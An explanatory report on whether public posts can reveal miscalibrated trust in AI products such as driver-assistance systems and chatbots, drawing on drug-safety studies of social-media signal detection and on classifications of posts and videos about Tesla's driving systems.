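# Mining users' public posts to detect miscalibrated trust in deployed AI systems

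## What miscalibrated trust is and how a public post can show it

Miscalibrated trust is a mismatch between what a person expects a system to do reliably and what it does reliably. The person may expect too much, like a driver who believes that a car's steering assistance will stop for a stalled lorry when it often will not, or too little, like an accountant who won't give a current chatbot any figures because an older one added badly. Engineers have studied both errors since the 1980s, mainly in people who operate automated machinery at work. AI products have since brought the problem to the general public, who post about it on forums such as Reddit, in product reviews and in videos filmed from the driver's seat.

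Some people's public posts show that they misunderstand an AI system. Companies already practise social listening, which means systematically collecting and analysing public posts to learn about people's experience of a product, and drug-safety researchers have searched posts for side effects of medicines. The same method might reveal that many users misunderstand an AI system before the misunderstanding hurts anyone. Its success depends first on what counts as a misunderstanding and how much of it a short post can show.

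### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions come from engineering psychology. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or sending a chatbot's draft letter without reading it. In their account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

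Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when trust falls short. "Undertrust" is the safer word for the shortfall, because a person can underrate a chatbot's arithmetic without being suspicious of it. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, like many others, reserve "distrust" for active suspicion.

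The corresponding words for behaviour are misuse and disuse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly, and disuse as neglect of it, which false alarms commonly cause. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and so encourage misuse and disuse by operators. A run of posts that show overtrust may therefore reflect a product's name or interface as much as its users.

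The definitions are sharper for AI advice because each piece of advice is right or wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured both objectively. They concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely appropriately, and they found no agreed metric for appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that researchers tend to measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, by varying how trustworthy a tool is and counting how often people follow it. Experimenters can do that because they know which answers were wrong, but someone reading posts usually doesn't know how often the poster followed the system or how often it was right.

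### Expected rate minus actual rate

A simple measure makes the missing pieces visible. For a given task, software version and set of conditions, let $e$ be the success rate the user expects and $a$ the actual success rate. Then

$$m = e - a$$

is the miscalibration: positive for overtrust, negative for undertrust.

In this example with invented numbers, a driver uses Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. The task is to hold the lane through a motorway exit in rain, on version 1 of the software, without correction from the driver. The driver expects success 99 times in 100, but tests show 90, so $m = 0.99 - 0.90 = +0.09$. Version 2 raises the actual rate to 0.995. The driver still expects 0.99, so $m$ is now −0.005, which is practically calibrated. For a neighbour who gave up on the system under version 1 and still expects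 0.60, $m$ is −0.395. In thick fog, version 2 succeeds at a rate of only 0.70, so the first driver's unchanged expectation of 0.99 gives $m = +0.29$.

The difference $m$ is a poor measure of danger when failures are rare. Someone who expects one failure in 10,000 and gets one in 1,000 has an $m$ of only 0.0009, although failures happen ten times as often as expected. The ratio of the two failure rates is more informative for rare and severe failures.

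Researchers can measure $e$ in a laboratory. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants a chatbot's answers with its explanations and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, of which the models got about half right, participants mostly overestimated this probability. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are long out of date, so the measured gap is too, but the method is still useful. Steyvers and colleagues summarised the gap with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. The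 absolute value discards the sign, which anyone looking for danger needs because overtrust and undertrust lead to different accidents.

Users express $e$ in phrases like "it never misses", and the reader has to guess what number that stands for. The value of $a$ has to come from the developer's tests or usage records, and it changes with each release, so a claim that is a misconception one year can be correct the next. For example, "Ask it what the weather is doing right now" is bad advice about a chatbot with no connection to the web but good advice about Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser, which looks the weather up.

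Releases can also lower a system's actual reliability. In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, an interview study of 103 drivers by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), one Tesla driver said, "When they introduce something new, something else breaks." A belief that was correct in March may therefore be wrong in April, even though the user has done nothing. This is why *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) insists that calibration requires a continuously updated view of a system's reliability. It also makes a post without a date and a system version very hard to score.

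More capable models do not reliably reduce miscalibrated trust, either. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people who had seen a model get something right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people picked for them, because people misjudged where those models would succeed.

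### What a post can contain, and what merely looks like it

The most direct evidence is a stated belief. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot and heard several beliefs that could also appear in public posts. A common one was that repeating a question later would produce the same answer if the underlying sources had not changed. This is not a safe assumption, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to participants, who felt no need to check them. Participants also blamed their own prompts when Copilot failed. A post that says "I must have asked it badly" expresses a belief that the system would have succeeded with a better prompt, though readers can easily mistake it for modesty.

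Other posts show behaviour, such as a video of a driver with their hands in their lap, or a user's account of pasting an answer into a report unread. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats high reliance combined with low checking as a possible sign of overreliance, and users sometimes describe doing this. Such posts show that someone relied on the system, but the belief behind that reliance has to be inferred.

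When a user reports surprise at a failure, the post shows that they expected the system to work, but not that their trust was miscalibrated. A user who correctly expects 99 successes in 100 will still be surprised by the one failure. Surprise is stronger evidence of miscalibrated trust when many users report it about a kind of failure that the developer knows to be common or that the manual describes. Surprise that something worked can similarly be a sign of too little trust.

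In other posts, users ask what is allowed, such as "May I look at my phone while it steers?" or "Can I give it my blood results?" These questions are useful for early warning because they show doubt, not yet a false belief, and the user may not have acted. If hundreds of owners ask the same question, the instructions have not answered it clearly.

Each of these can be confused with something else. A joke can use the same words as a sincere statement of belief. So can promotion, whether the poster sells the product or just loves it, which makes a promotional claim poor evidence of what the poster expects. The claim may still cause other people's errors, as Nordhoff and Hagenzieker list overselling on social media among the causes of unrealistic expectations.

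Stunts and knowing risk-taking look like overtrust. Of the 103 drivers interviewed, 79% correctly answered that Tesla's Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and most understood that it needs constant supervision. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that this understanding did not prevent misuse. One driver had written an entire email at the wheel of a Model X, knowing that its camera was not monitoring the driver, and said that the Model 3's camera made this impossible. Another said of being driven off a cliff, "I could care less." For such drivers, $m$ may be close to zero even though the danger is real. Better information would do little for them, but a camera that tracks the driver's eyes might do more.

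Plain complaints about quality are the most common posts that look like evidence of miscalibrated trust but need not be. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had encountered inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, so a complaint about an error is ordinary and need not reveal a false belief. It also doesn't reveal how often the system succeeds. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models to use after showing them a web page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. How much a person's opinion of the model changed with use depended on whether it had met their expectations and on how confident they felt working with it. Their performance on the tasks did not predict the change. Praise and complaints therefore give some information about $e$ and almost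 none about $a$.

The invented posts below show how these readings compete.

| Invented post | Most likely reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Dad can't see much since his eye operation, but the car drives him home anyway." | Overtrust, stated and acted on | Whether the car is Level 2, and whether the post is a joke |
| "Two hours of motorway, whole inbox cleared. It drives, I work." | Ambiguous: overtrust or knowing risk-taking | Whether the driver knows that supervision is compulsory |
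| "Do I still need to watch the road after it changes lanes by itself?" | Doubt about the rules, with no false belief yet | What the driver did before asking |
| "The chatbot gave me five court cases with links, so they went straight into the filing." | Overtrust | Whether anyone opened the links |
| "Third wrong answer today. Useless since the update." | Complaint about quality | What the user expected, and whether they acted on a wrong answer |
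| "Never let a chatbot near your accounts. They can't add." | Ambiguous: undertrust or an accurate warning | Which version, and whether it can run a calculator |

The second and last posts leave out the fact needed to decide whether trust is miscalibrated. One follow-up question to the commuter might be enough. For the post about the accounts, the analyst needs the version number and a test result, and posters often cannot supply even the version. Seymour and colleagues observe that companies build the same few models into many products and hide the markers that show which one is running.

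### From false belief to accident

The cruise ship Royal Majesty is one of Lee and See's examples of misplaced trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The same sequence can occur with other systems. A person holds a false belief about what a system can do and relies on it accordingly. Then a situation arises that the system cannot handle, nobody corrects the problem in time, and there is an accident.

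People can post at every link in the chain. They state beliefs and ask questions at the start, sometimes before they have used the product at all. They share videos and boasts while they rely on it, a period that may last for years without incident. When the hard situation arises and the user recovers, the near miss produces the most useful posts of surprise, because these identify the task and often the conditions. An accident will also prompt many posts, but they come too late to prevent it.

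The chain usually stops before harm occurs, because most people with a mistaken idea of their car never meet the situation that exposes it. A post from an early link therefore gives more warning than a report of a near miss, but it is weaker evidence that harm will follow. Some links leave no trace in posts. The Royal Majesty's crew noticed nothing surprising for 24 hours, and a user who never notices a chatbot's error will not post about it. The order can also reverse, when long successful use of a system that rarely fails creates the false belief. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's model includes a loop in which use affects the driver's judgement of the system, and one of their drivers said that Autopilot had "induced that level of trust by its consistency". The US road-safety regulator eventually described the outcome for Autopilot as a gap between drivers' expectations and the system's capabilities.

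### Precision, recall and agreement

Nobody can read millions of posts, so researchers train software to flag the relevant ones and measure its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant posts that the software flags. Suppose that 100 posts in 10,000 show overtrust, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Recall is 90%, but precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so more than five in six flagged posts are false alarms. Precision is this low because overtrust is rare in these posts. Parasuraman and Riley made the same point about warning systems in 1997, writing that designers who ignore how rare a condition is produce systems that give false alarms, and that people then stop using them. A safety team would probably also stop using a classifier if most of the posts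 it flagged were false alarms, such as jokes.

Both scores presuppose that someone knows which posts are relevant. In practice several people label the same posts, and researchers check how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters when a category is rare. If two annotators each mark 10 posts in 100 as overtrust and have only five in common, they still agree on 90 posts, nearly all of them posts that neither marked. Kappa corrects for this:

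$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two people who each marked 10% of posts at random would agree on 82% of them. Observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues had five people label each of 2,690 Reddit posts as expressing trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. Average agreement was 77%, with a kappa of 0.42, and the researchers discarded posts on which fewer than three of the five agreed. Their best classifier reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.91 on distrust, but its recall was 0.15 on the mixed and ironic posts that expressed both trust and distrust. These scores cover only the posts that people found easier to label. The labels also record only attitude,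 so to find miscalibration, an annotator must judge whether the attitude fits what the system could do at the time.

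## Drug safety: tests of whether posts reveal harms early

For about ten years, drug-safety researchers have tested whether public posts could have revealed harms before regulators or companies recognised them. The results are mostly discouraging, even though the task is easier than detecting misplaced trust in AI. The researchers have to decide whether a post describes a symptom in someone who took a medicine, which is simpler than judging whether a poster's expectations match what a product could do at the time. They also have official records of when each harm was recognised, which they can compare with the dates of earlier posts.

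### Monitoring medicines after they go on sale

Clinical trials are too small to catch rare harms. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of including even one case. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale to find harms that trials missed. It relies heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a patient or health professional chooses to tell a company or regulator about a suspected problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps these reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The World Health Organization's monitoring programme has an international collection called VigiBase.

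Specialists code each report with terms from MedDRA, a standard international medical vocabulary, so that "threw up twice" and "vomiting" count as the same event. Analysts then search the coded reports for signals, which are unconfirmed indications of a new or changed safety problem that deserve investigation. If investigators confirm the problem, the regulator may require a new warning on the label or, rarely, take the medicine off the market.

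Most harms never reach these databases. Pierce, Bouri and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals*, cite an estimate that as many as 96% of adverse drug events go unreported. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* adds that analysts can wait a long time to access the reports people do send. Posts seemed to avoid both problems, because a patient who would never fill in an official form might complain on a forum about a new rash the evening it appears.

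### Turning posts into counts

Pierce and colleagues began by searching public Facebook and Twitter posts for drug brand names, generic names and common misspellings. They included "vivance" as a misspelling of Vyvanse, a drug for attention deficit disorder, but excluded "la vivance" because it brought in unrelated French posts.

A dictionary then translated slang into MedDRA terms. Curators had built it by hand over four years, adding phrases as they came across them, and it linked 8,857 everyday expressions to 1,956 medical terms. "I look like a lobster", for example, became erythema (reddened skin). A presentation from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists "googly eyed" and "seeing weird" among the phrases for eyesight problems. Such a dictionary can match only phrases that somebody has already entered.

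Next, software scored how closely each post resembled a report of an adverse event, using patterns from posts that trained coders had labelled. It also deleted spam, removed personal details and merged duplicates, which helps avoid counting one widely shared story as many patients. Finally, drug-safety doctors read the posts that matched the problems under study.

Doctors cannot read every post, so analysts screen many drugs at once using disproportionality, a measure of whether people mention a product and a problem together more often than expected from how often they mention each one. In an invented example, an analyst has 100,000 posts about medicines, of which 1,000 are about drug A.

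| | Mention the symptom | Do not mention it | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 330 | 99,670 | 100,000 |

The simplest statistic is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides the symptom's share of posts on drug A by its share of posts on all other drugs:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{30/1{,}000}{300/99{,}000} = \frac{3\%}{0.303\%} \approx 9.9$$

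People therefore mention the symptom about ten times as often in posts on drug A as in posts on other drugs. The guide *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes two common alternatives. The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares and gives 10.2 here. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected posts. If drug and symptom were unrelated, we would expect 1,000 × 330 / 100,000 = 3.3 posts, so the 30 observed posts give an information component of about 3.2.

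Small counts can produce misleadingly large ratios. A single post where the analyst expected 0.01 gives a ratio of 100. The usual version of the information component therefore adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. This reduces the ratio to 1.5/0.51, or about 3, and barely changes the result for drug A. In practice, the choice of statistic matters less than the threshold at which an analyst treats a ratio as an alert.

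### Why a ratio of 9.9 is not proof

A drug may not cause the symptoms its users mention. If drug A treats migraine, its users will mention headaches far more often than other people do, because headaches are the reason they take it. The ratio of the two rates cannot show whether the illness or the drug caused the headaches. Posts also often leave out what else the person was taking, which could have caused the symptom.

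Publicity can also produce a high ratio. Suppose 20 of the 30 posts repeat one news story about the symptom. Without them, drug A has 10 mentions in 980 posts and the ratio falls to about 3.4. A rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by a rise in the problem is called stimulated reporting. It is harder to remove when patients write in their own words after reading the news. *AskGLP1* (2026), an analysis of posts about weight-loss and diabetes drugs, found that the share of semaglutide posts mentioning hair loss rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 2.2% in 2025. More users may have been losing hair, or more may have heard that the drug could cause it.

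The ratio also does not show how common a side effect is, because its denominator is posts, not patients. In *AskGLP1*, nausea appears in 38.3% of semaglutide posts and 29.1% of tirzepatide posts. These percentages cover only posts that report at least one side effect, and people who feel fine have less reason to post, so neither figure can be read as a patient's chance of nausea.

A harmful drug can also have a low ratio if many of the other drugs in the table cause the same symptom. Disproportionality is useful for deciding which drug-symptom pairs to investigate first, but the investigation needs other evidence, such as medical records.

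### Testing a method on the past

Researchers backtest a method to check whether it gives early warning. They apply it to old data as though they did not know what happened next. This requires a reference set of drug–event pairs with known outcomes. The positive controls are pairs that regulators or companies later recognised as real problems, and the date of recognition is the index date. The negative controls are pairs with no known connection. A good method raises alerts for many positive controls before their index dates and for few negative controls. Its lead time is the interval between the first usable signal in posts and the date the problem was recognised by other means.

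The cut-off at the index date is essential. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) argues that including later data would test whether a method can confirm known associations rather than detect new ones. This applies to posts because once a regulator issues a warning, people discuss it, and any counting method will find the pair.

Researchers test spontaneous reports in the same way. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) describes a test that scored FAERS reports from 2015 to 2019 against later changes to FDA labels. It covered 69 drugs, all of which had gained new safety information on their labels within two years of launch. This choice guaranteed that every drug had a label change to detect, but a method that does well on such drugs may do worse on a typical medicine.

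In a reference set, negative controls are less reliable than positive ones because nobody can prove that a drug never causes an event. Researchers instead use drug-event pairs that look unlikely. Pierce and colleagues made theirs by randomly matching the drugs in their study with events linked to other drugs. FDA reviewers then checked the labels and found that four of these pairs were listed side effects, which left six negative controls.

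### The WEB-RADR test

The largest backtest of posts came from WEB-RADR, a European project of regulators, drug companies and researchers that ran from 2014 to 2017. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) tested whether standard disproportionality methods work on Twitter and Facebook posts for a broad range of medicines.

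Caster and colleagues studied 75 drugs and used two reference sets. WEB-RADR's own set had 200 validated safety signals, and an older set by Harpaz and colleagues had 62 changes to US drug labels. Caster's team retrieved 4.3 million posts for the drugs in the first set and 2.0 million for those in the second, all written between March 2012 and March 2015. Software extracted the drugs and events from the posts. The team also took VigiBase reports from the same three years.

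They then applied the PRR, the information component and plain counting to each source. They scored the results by how many positive controls a method flagged before their index dates, and by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows how many true problems a method catches, and how many false ones it flags, as the alert threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true problem above a randomly chosen false one, so a perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

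| Score | Reference set | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the index date, best method | 200 validated signals | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Flagged before the index date, best method | 62 US label changes | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |
| Area under the curve, range across methods | 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Area under the curve, range across methods | 62 US label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |

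The early flags for 31 true problems (16%) carry almost no information, because the areas under the curve were near 0.5. At that level, a threshold low enough to flag 16% of the true problems would also flag roughly 16% of the false ones. VigiBase did better, but even its best method missed two thirds of the validated signals. In real use, though, analysts also have older reports, and doctors who read individual cases.

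Caster and colleagues concluded that broad statistical screening of Twitter and Facebook "cannot be recommended at the expense of other pharmacovigilance activities". They limited this conclusion to the methods then available for recognising adverse events in text, and acknowledged shortcomings in their own. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024) are much harsher in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*. They call the study's software, which mainly looked for matching strings of text, extremely basic even for its time, and they think this severely weakens the conclusion.

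Other results from the project partly support them. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), which funded WEB-RADR, reported that recall doubled when researchers added the wording of past VigiBase reports to the MedDRA terms. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the terms alone must have missed at least half of the relevant mentions. A method that misses so many mentions has little chance of detecting a rare event early.

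Poor text recognition may be only part of the explanation. Better software cannot find a side effect that nobody has posted about, and people use Twitter and Facebook for general chat, where few describe an illness in detail. The reference set may also have favoured VigiBase. The 200 signals in the set were problems that drug companies had already recognised, and companies often recognise problems through spontaneous reports. A harm that appeared only in posts could not count as a success unless another channel later detected it.

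### Ten alerts and sixty comparisons

Pierce and colleagues asked a narrower question: whether posts would have shown a safety problem before the FDA identified it, if someone had been looking for exactly that problem. They chose ten safety signals that the FDA had identified between 2011 and 2014 and collected posts from the two years before each. People did the final reading of the posts.

They gathered 935,246 posts, and their software flagged 98,252 of these as resembling adverse events. Only 13 matched one of the ten problems well enough for a medical reviewer to assess whether the product was the cause. For two of the ten, the posts contained enough information to justify further investigation: inflamed blood vessels in users of dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug, and burns from a Banana Boat sunscreen spray that could catch fire. A post came before the first FAERS report for one of these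 two problems and after it for the other.

So the researchers found one early warning in ten attempts, even though they knew in advance what to look for. A company monitoring posts in real time would not have known, and would have had to pick out the same few posts from all the others. The six negative controls produced no false alarms, but six are too few to show much, since a method with a false-alarm rate of nearly 40% could pass all of them by chance about one time in 20. Pierce and colleagues also dropped skin reactions to acetaminophen (paracetamol) from the study because there were too many posts about the drug to review. They found the results promising enough to recommend posts as an addition to traditional reporting. Several of them, including Pierce, worked for Epidemico, the company whose monitoring platform WEB-RADR adapted.

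Golder and colleagues searched for studies published since 2017 that compared side effects in posts with those in any other source, and found 60. Most found broadly similar patterns in both, but lower frequencies in posts. Many found that the side effects in posts were less serious, and several found some that were new or that appeared earlier in posts. Most of the studies' researchers recommended using posts to supplement other sources.

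The number of favourable studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Golder and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality or combine their results. They also note that many conclusions in this field come from case studies, and that the choice of case can affect the outcome. A team that picks a famous side effect and then finds early posts about it has shown that such posts existed, but not how many false alarms a monitor would have had to investigate before finding them. WEB-RADR measured false alarms and got poor results for Twitter and Facebook.

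The type of site may explain some of the disagreement. Several of the studies in which posts revealed problems earlier used health forums, where patients write at length about one illness. These forums have their own biases. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared reviews on the site AskaPatient with FAERS reports. People reviewing atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, were on average ten years younger than the patients in FAERS. About 2.5% of their pain complaints were serious, compared with 38.2% in FAERS. A site like this could reveal muscle aches early but still miss reactions that put people in hospital.

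### Where WEB-RADR still recommended posts

WEB-RADR still named some niches where posts could help drug-safety teams, including the misuse and abuse of medicines and exposure during pregnancy. IMI also listed three MedDRA terms as "hot spots", where posts might add to other evidence or even be used on their own: "skin discomfort", "drug tolerance" and "elevated mood".

Official channels are weak in these niches. Trials usually exclude pregnant women, so little is known about the effects of many medicines in pregnancy when they go on sale, but a woman may mention both her pregnancy and her prescription in ordinary posts. Someone who takes a painkiller for pleasure has good reason not to tell a doctor, but may discuss the dose freely with strangers under a pseudonym. That person may also not think anything has gone wrong, and so see no reason to report it.

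There is less evidence about misuse than about side effects. Golder and colleagues excluded studies whose main subject was drug abuse, overdose, medication errors or failure to follow instructions, because they wanted to know how medicines behave in normal use. Their 60 comparisons therefore cannot show that posts reveal misuse earlier than other sources do.

### What language models have changed

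WEB-RADR's software could recognize a phrase like "googly eyed" only if somebody had entered it in a dictionary. A large language model can usually infer the phrase's meaning from the rest of the post, so the most obvious explanation for WEB-RADR's poor result may no longer apply. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models against physicians' annotations, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best models scored 0.969 on the names of medicines and 0.912 on the names of side effects. No model scored above 0.476 on how long a side effect lasted, partly because patients often describe duration vaguely.

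Yu and colleagues then extracted side effects from 466,525 Reddit posts and 60,782 reviews on the health site WebMD, and compared the dates with FAERS. For the antidepressant sertraline, many side effects appeared in the posts and reviews hundreds of days before the corresponding FDA date. This does not establish the early warning that WEB-RADR failed to find, because the study compared first mentions. A single post counted, whether or not anyone could have recognised it as a signal at the time.

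Comparing sources by the date of first mention favours the larger source. Suppose one post in 10,000 mentions a symptom by coincidence. On a site with 50 relevant posts a day, the first coincidental mention should come after about 200 days. In an official database with five reports a day and the same rate of coincidence, it should take about 2,000 days. The site would appear to detect the side effect nearly five years earlier, even though the side effect does not exist. A fair test would count how many posts had accumulated by each date and apply the same threshold to false drug-symptom pairs, as Caster and colleagues did.

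In *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) analysed 410,198 Reddit posts to look for side effects that nobody has yet confirmed. They identified 67,008 people who said they had taken semaglutide or tirzepatide, 43.5% of whom described at least one side effect. Nausea was the most common, as expected, which suggests that the method works. The less expected complaints included irregular periods, chills and hot flushes.

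Penn Engineering's *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects* (2026) describes these as symptoms that warrant further study, which is the right way to treat a signal. Rapid weight loss can itself disturb the menstrual cycle, so the drugs may be only an indirect cause of menstrual changes. If regulators later confirm any of these effects, the lead time can be measured from the study's publication date, without the influence of hindsight. Until then, the effects are plausible candidates, and it is unknown how many will prove false.

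Reviews of the field show the same imbalance between reading text and detecting harm. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026) found 100 studies on using language software to identify or analyse adverse drug events in posts. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of large language models, ten of them on social media and similar patient-written text. The models did best at narrow tasks such as extracting names. Most studies used old data or standard benchmarks, and few tested a system on new cases as they arrived. Two reviewers separately rated the studies for bias. One judged 58 of the 83 to be at high risk because of how the evaluations were designed, and the other judged 63 to be.

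Kim and colleagues also report that models checking for dangerous drug interactions often caught the real ones but flagged many others that were not in the reference standard. A monitor with this fault would find more true signals than WEB-RADR's software, but they would be hard to pick out among the false alarms. Language models have therefore changed the conclusion about recognising side effects in text, but none of these studies overturns WEB-RADR's conclusion about early detection. To revisit that conclusion, researchers would have to repeat the WEB-RADR test with a current model, the same kind of controls and a cut-off at each index date. The reference sets needed for such a test are improving. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* used a language model to work out when each side effect first appeared in successive versions of European product information.

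### From side effects to misunderstandings

Misunderstanding a product is more like misusing a medicine than having a side effect. A patient with a rash notices it and may ask online whether the new tablets are to blame. A person who wrongly believes that a double dose is safe has no symptom to notice, and mentions the belief only in passing while describing what they do. The same is true of a driver who thinks that a car will stop for any obstacle. WEB-RADR's poor scores came mostly from looking for side effects, so mining posts that describe behaviour may work better than those scores suggest. It may also work worse, because software can recognise "rash" far more easily than an unstated false belief.

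The sunscreen in the study by Pierce and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of this. It was the only one of the ten products that was not a prescription medicine, and its danger depended on how people used it, since the spray catches fire only near a flame or spark. It was also one of the two products for which posts were informative. This is only one case, but it fits WEB-RADR's view that posts are most useful where the problem lies in people's behaviour.

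The counting methods carry over less easily to trust in AI, because they assume a shared vocabulary. MedDRA lets two teams agree that they are both counting erythema, but there is no agreed list of mistaken beliefs about AI. One team might treat "it sees stopped lorries" and "it will warn me in time" as two misconceptions, while another might combine them as overtrust in the car. The same posts would then produce different counts and ratios.

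Disproportionality also misses problems that all products share, because the PRR compares one product with others. If 3% of the posts about every chatbot show that the writer thinks it checks its facts before answering, the ratio for each chatbot is 1 and no alert appears, however dangerous the belief. To detect the problem, an analyst would have to compare the belief with what the chatbot does.

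AI products also have no reference set of confirmed misunderstandings with index dates. Drug regulators create one as a by-product of their work because each label change leaves a dated record. An AI company may reword a warning or redesign a button without saying which mistake it had noticed or when. Researchers can reconstruct some dates from investigations and recalls, but these over-represent misunderstandings that ended in accidents. Without a set that also includes false alarms, nobody can produce a table for AI like the one Caster and colleagues produced for medicines.

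Finally, a medicine such as sertraline keeps the same active ingredient, so Pierce and colleagues could reasonably pool two years of posts about a drug, but an AI product may go through ten versions in that time. If the 1,000 posts on drug A had been about such a product, with 100 posts for each version, the 30 mentions might all concern one faulty version, a rate of 30%, or they might be spread evenly at three per version. The pooled ratio would be 9.9 in both cases. The analyst could tell them apart only if the posts gave the version. Even then, three mentions in 100 posts would be too few to show whether a new version had made things better or worse.

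## Studies that classify posts and videos about AI

Since 2017, researchers have sorted public posts and videos about AI products by the problem described, the attitude expressed, the harm reported and the poster's mood. Finding miscalibrated trust also requires checking each poster's expectation against what the system could do at the time, a step the large studies don't include. Their results still show which parts of the work can now be done cheaply by software and which misunderstandings a search for complaints will miss.

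### Reading posts by hand

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system despite its name, so the driver must supervise it at all times. In *When Self-Driving Fails*, Linja, Mamun and Mueller (2022) studied social media posts in which people described problems with FSD. They coded the problems and the kinds of explanation other users offered. Typical problems included poor lane-keeping and phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Other users also suggested workarounds. The researchers considered whether such exchanges could help train new drivers.

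During peer review, the researchers added a count of posts that involved a violated expectation, where the car did something the driver had not expected. This is the closest that any study of posts described here comes to measuring miscalibrated trust, but a rare fault will surprise even a well-calibrated driver. To distinguish that driver from one who thought the car never brakes without cause, a coder needs to know what the driver believed beforehand, which may be clear from the post, and how often the fault occurs, which probably only Tesla knows.

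The explanations may be more revealing than the problems, because each one states a belief about how the system works. Suppose owners tell one another that when the car brakes under a bridge, it is only reacting to shadows, and that they should press the accelerator. An owner who believes this may accelerate towards a pedestrian standing under a bridge. In *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla*, Mamun and Mueller (2023) found that forum advice made people better at anticipating hazards in simulated scenarios. A developer could still search the same threads for popular explanations that are false.

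One reviewer objected that the study was purely descriptive and might not apply to other cars. Linja and colleagues replied that FSD was the first such system in widespread use, so they could not have done this kind of analysis on any other. A description of what confuses owners is a good start for early warning. But a collection of problem posts can't show how common the confusion is, because it leaves out drivers who had no problem and drivers who had one without noticing.

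### What video adds

Brown and Laurier (2017), in *The Trouble with Autopilots*, used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to study how drivers, and the people in other cars, interpreted what the vehicles did. Companies were testing the technology on public roads but publishing little of their data, so Brown used YouTube. Vice reported that he had collected 93 videos. Most showed Autopilot, several showed similar systems from Volvo and Honda, and nine showed Google's cars.

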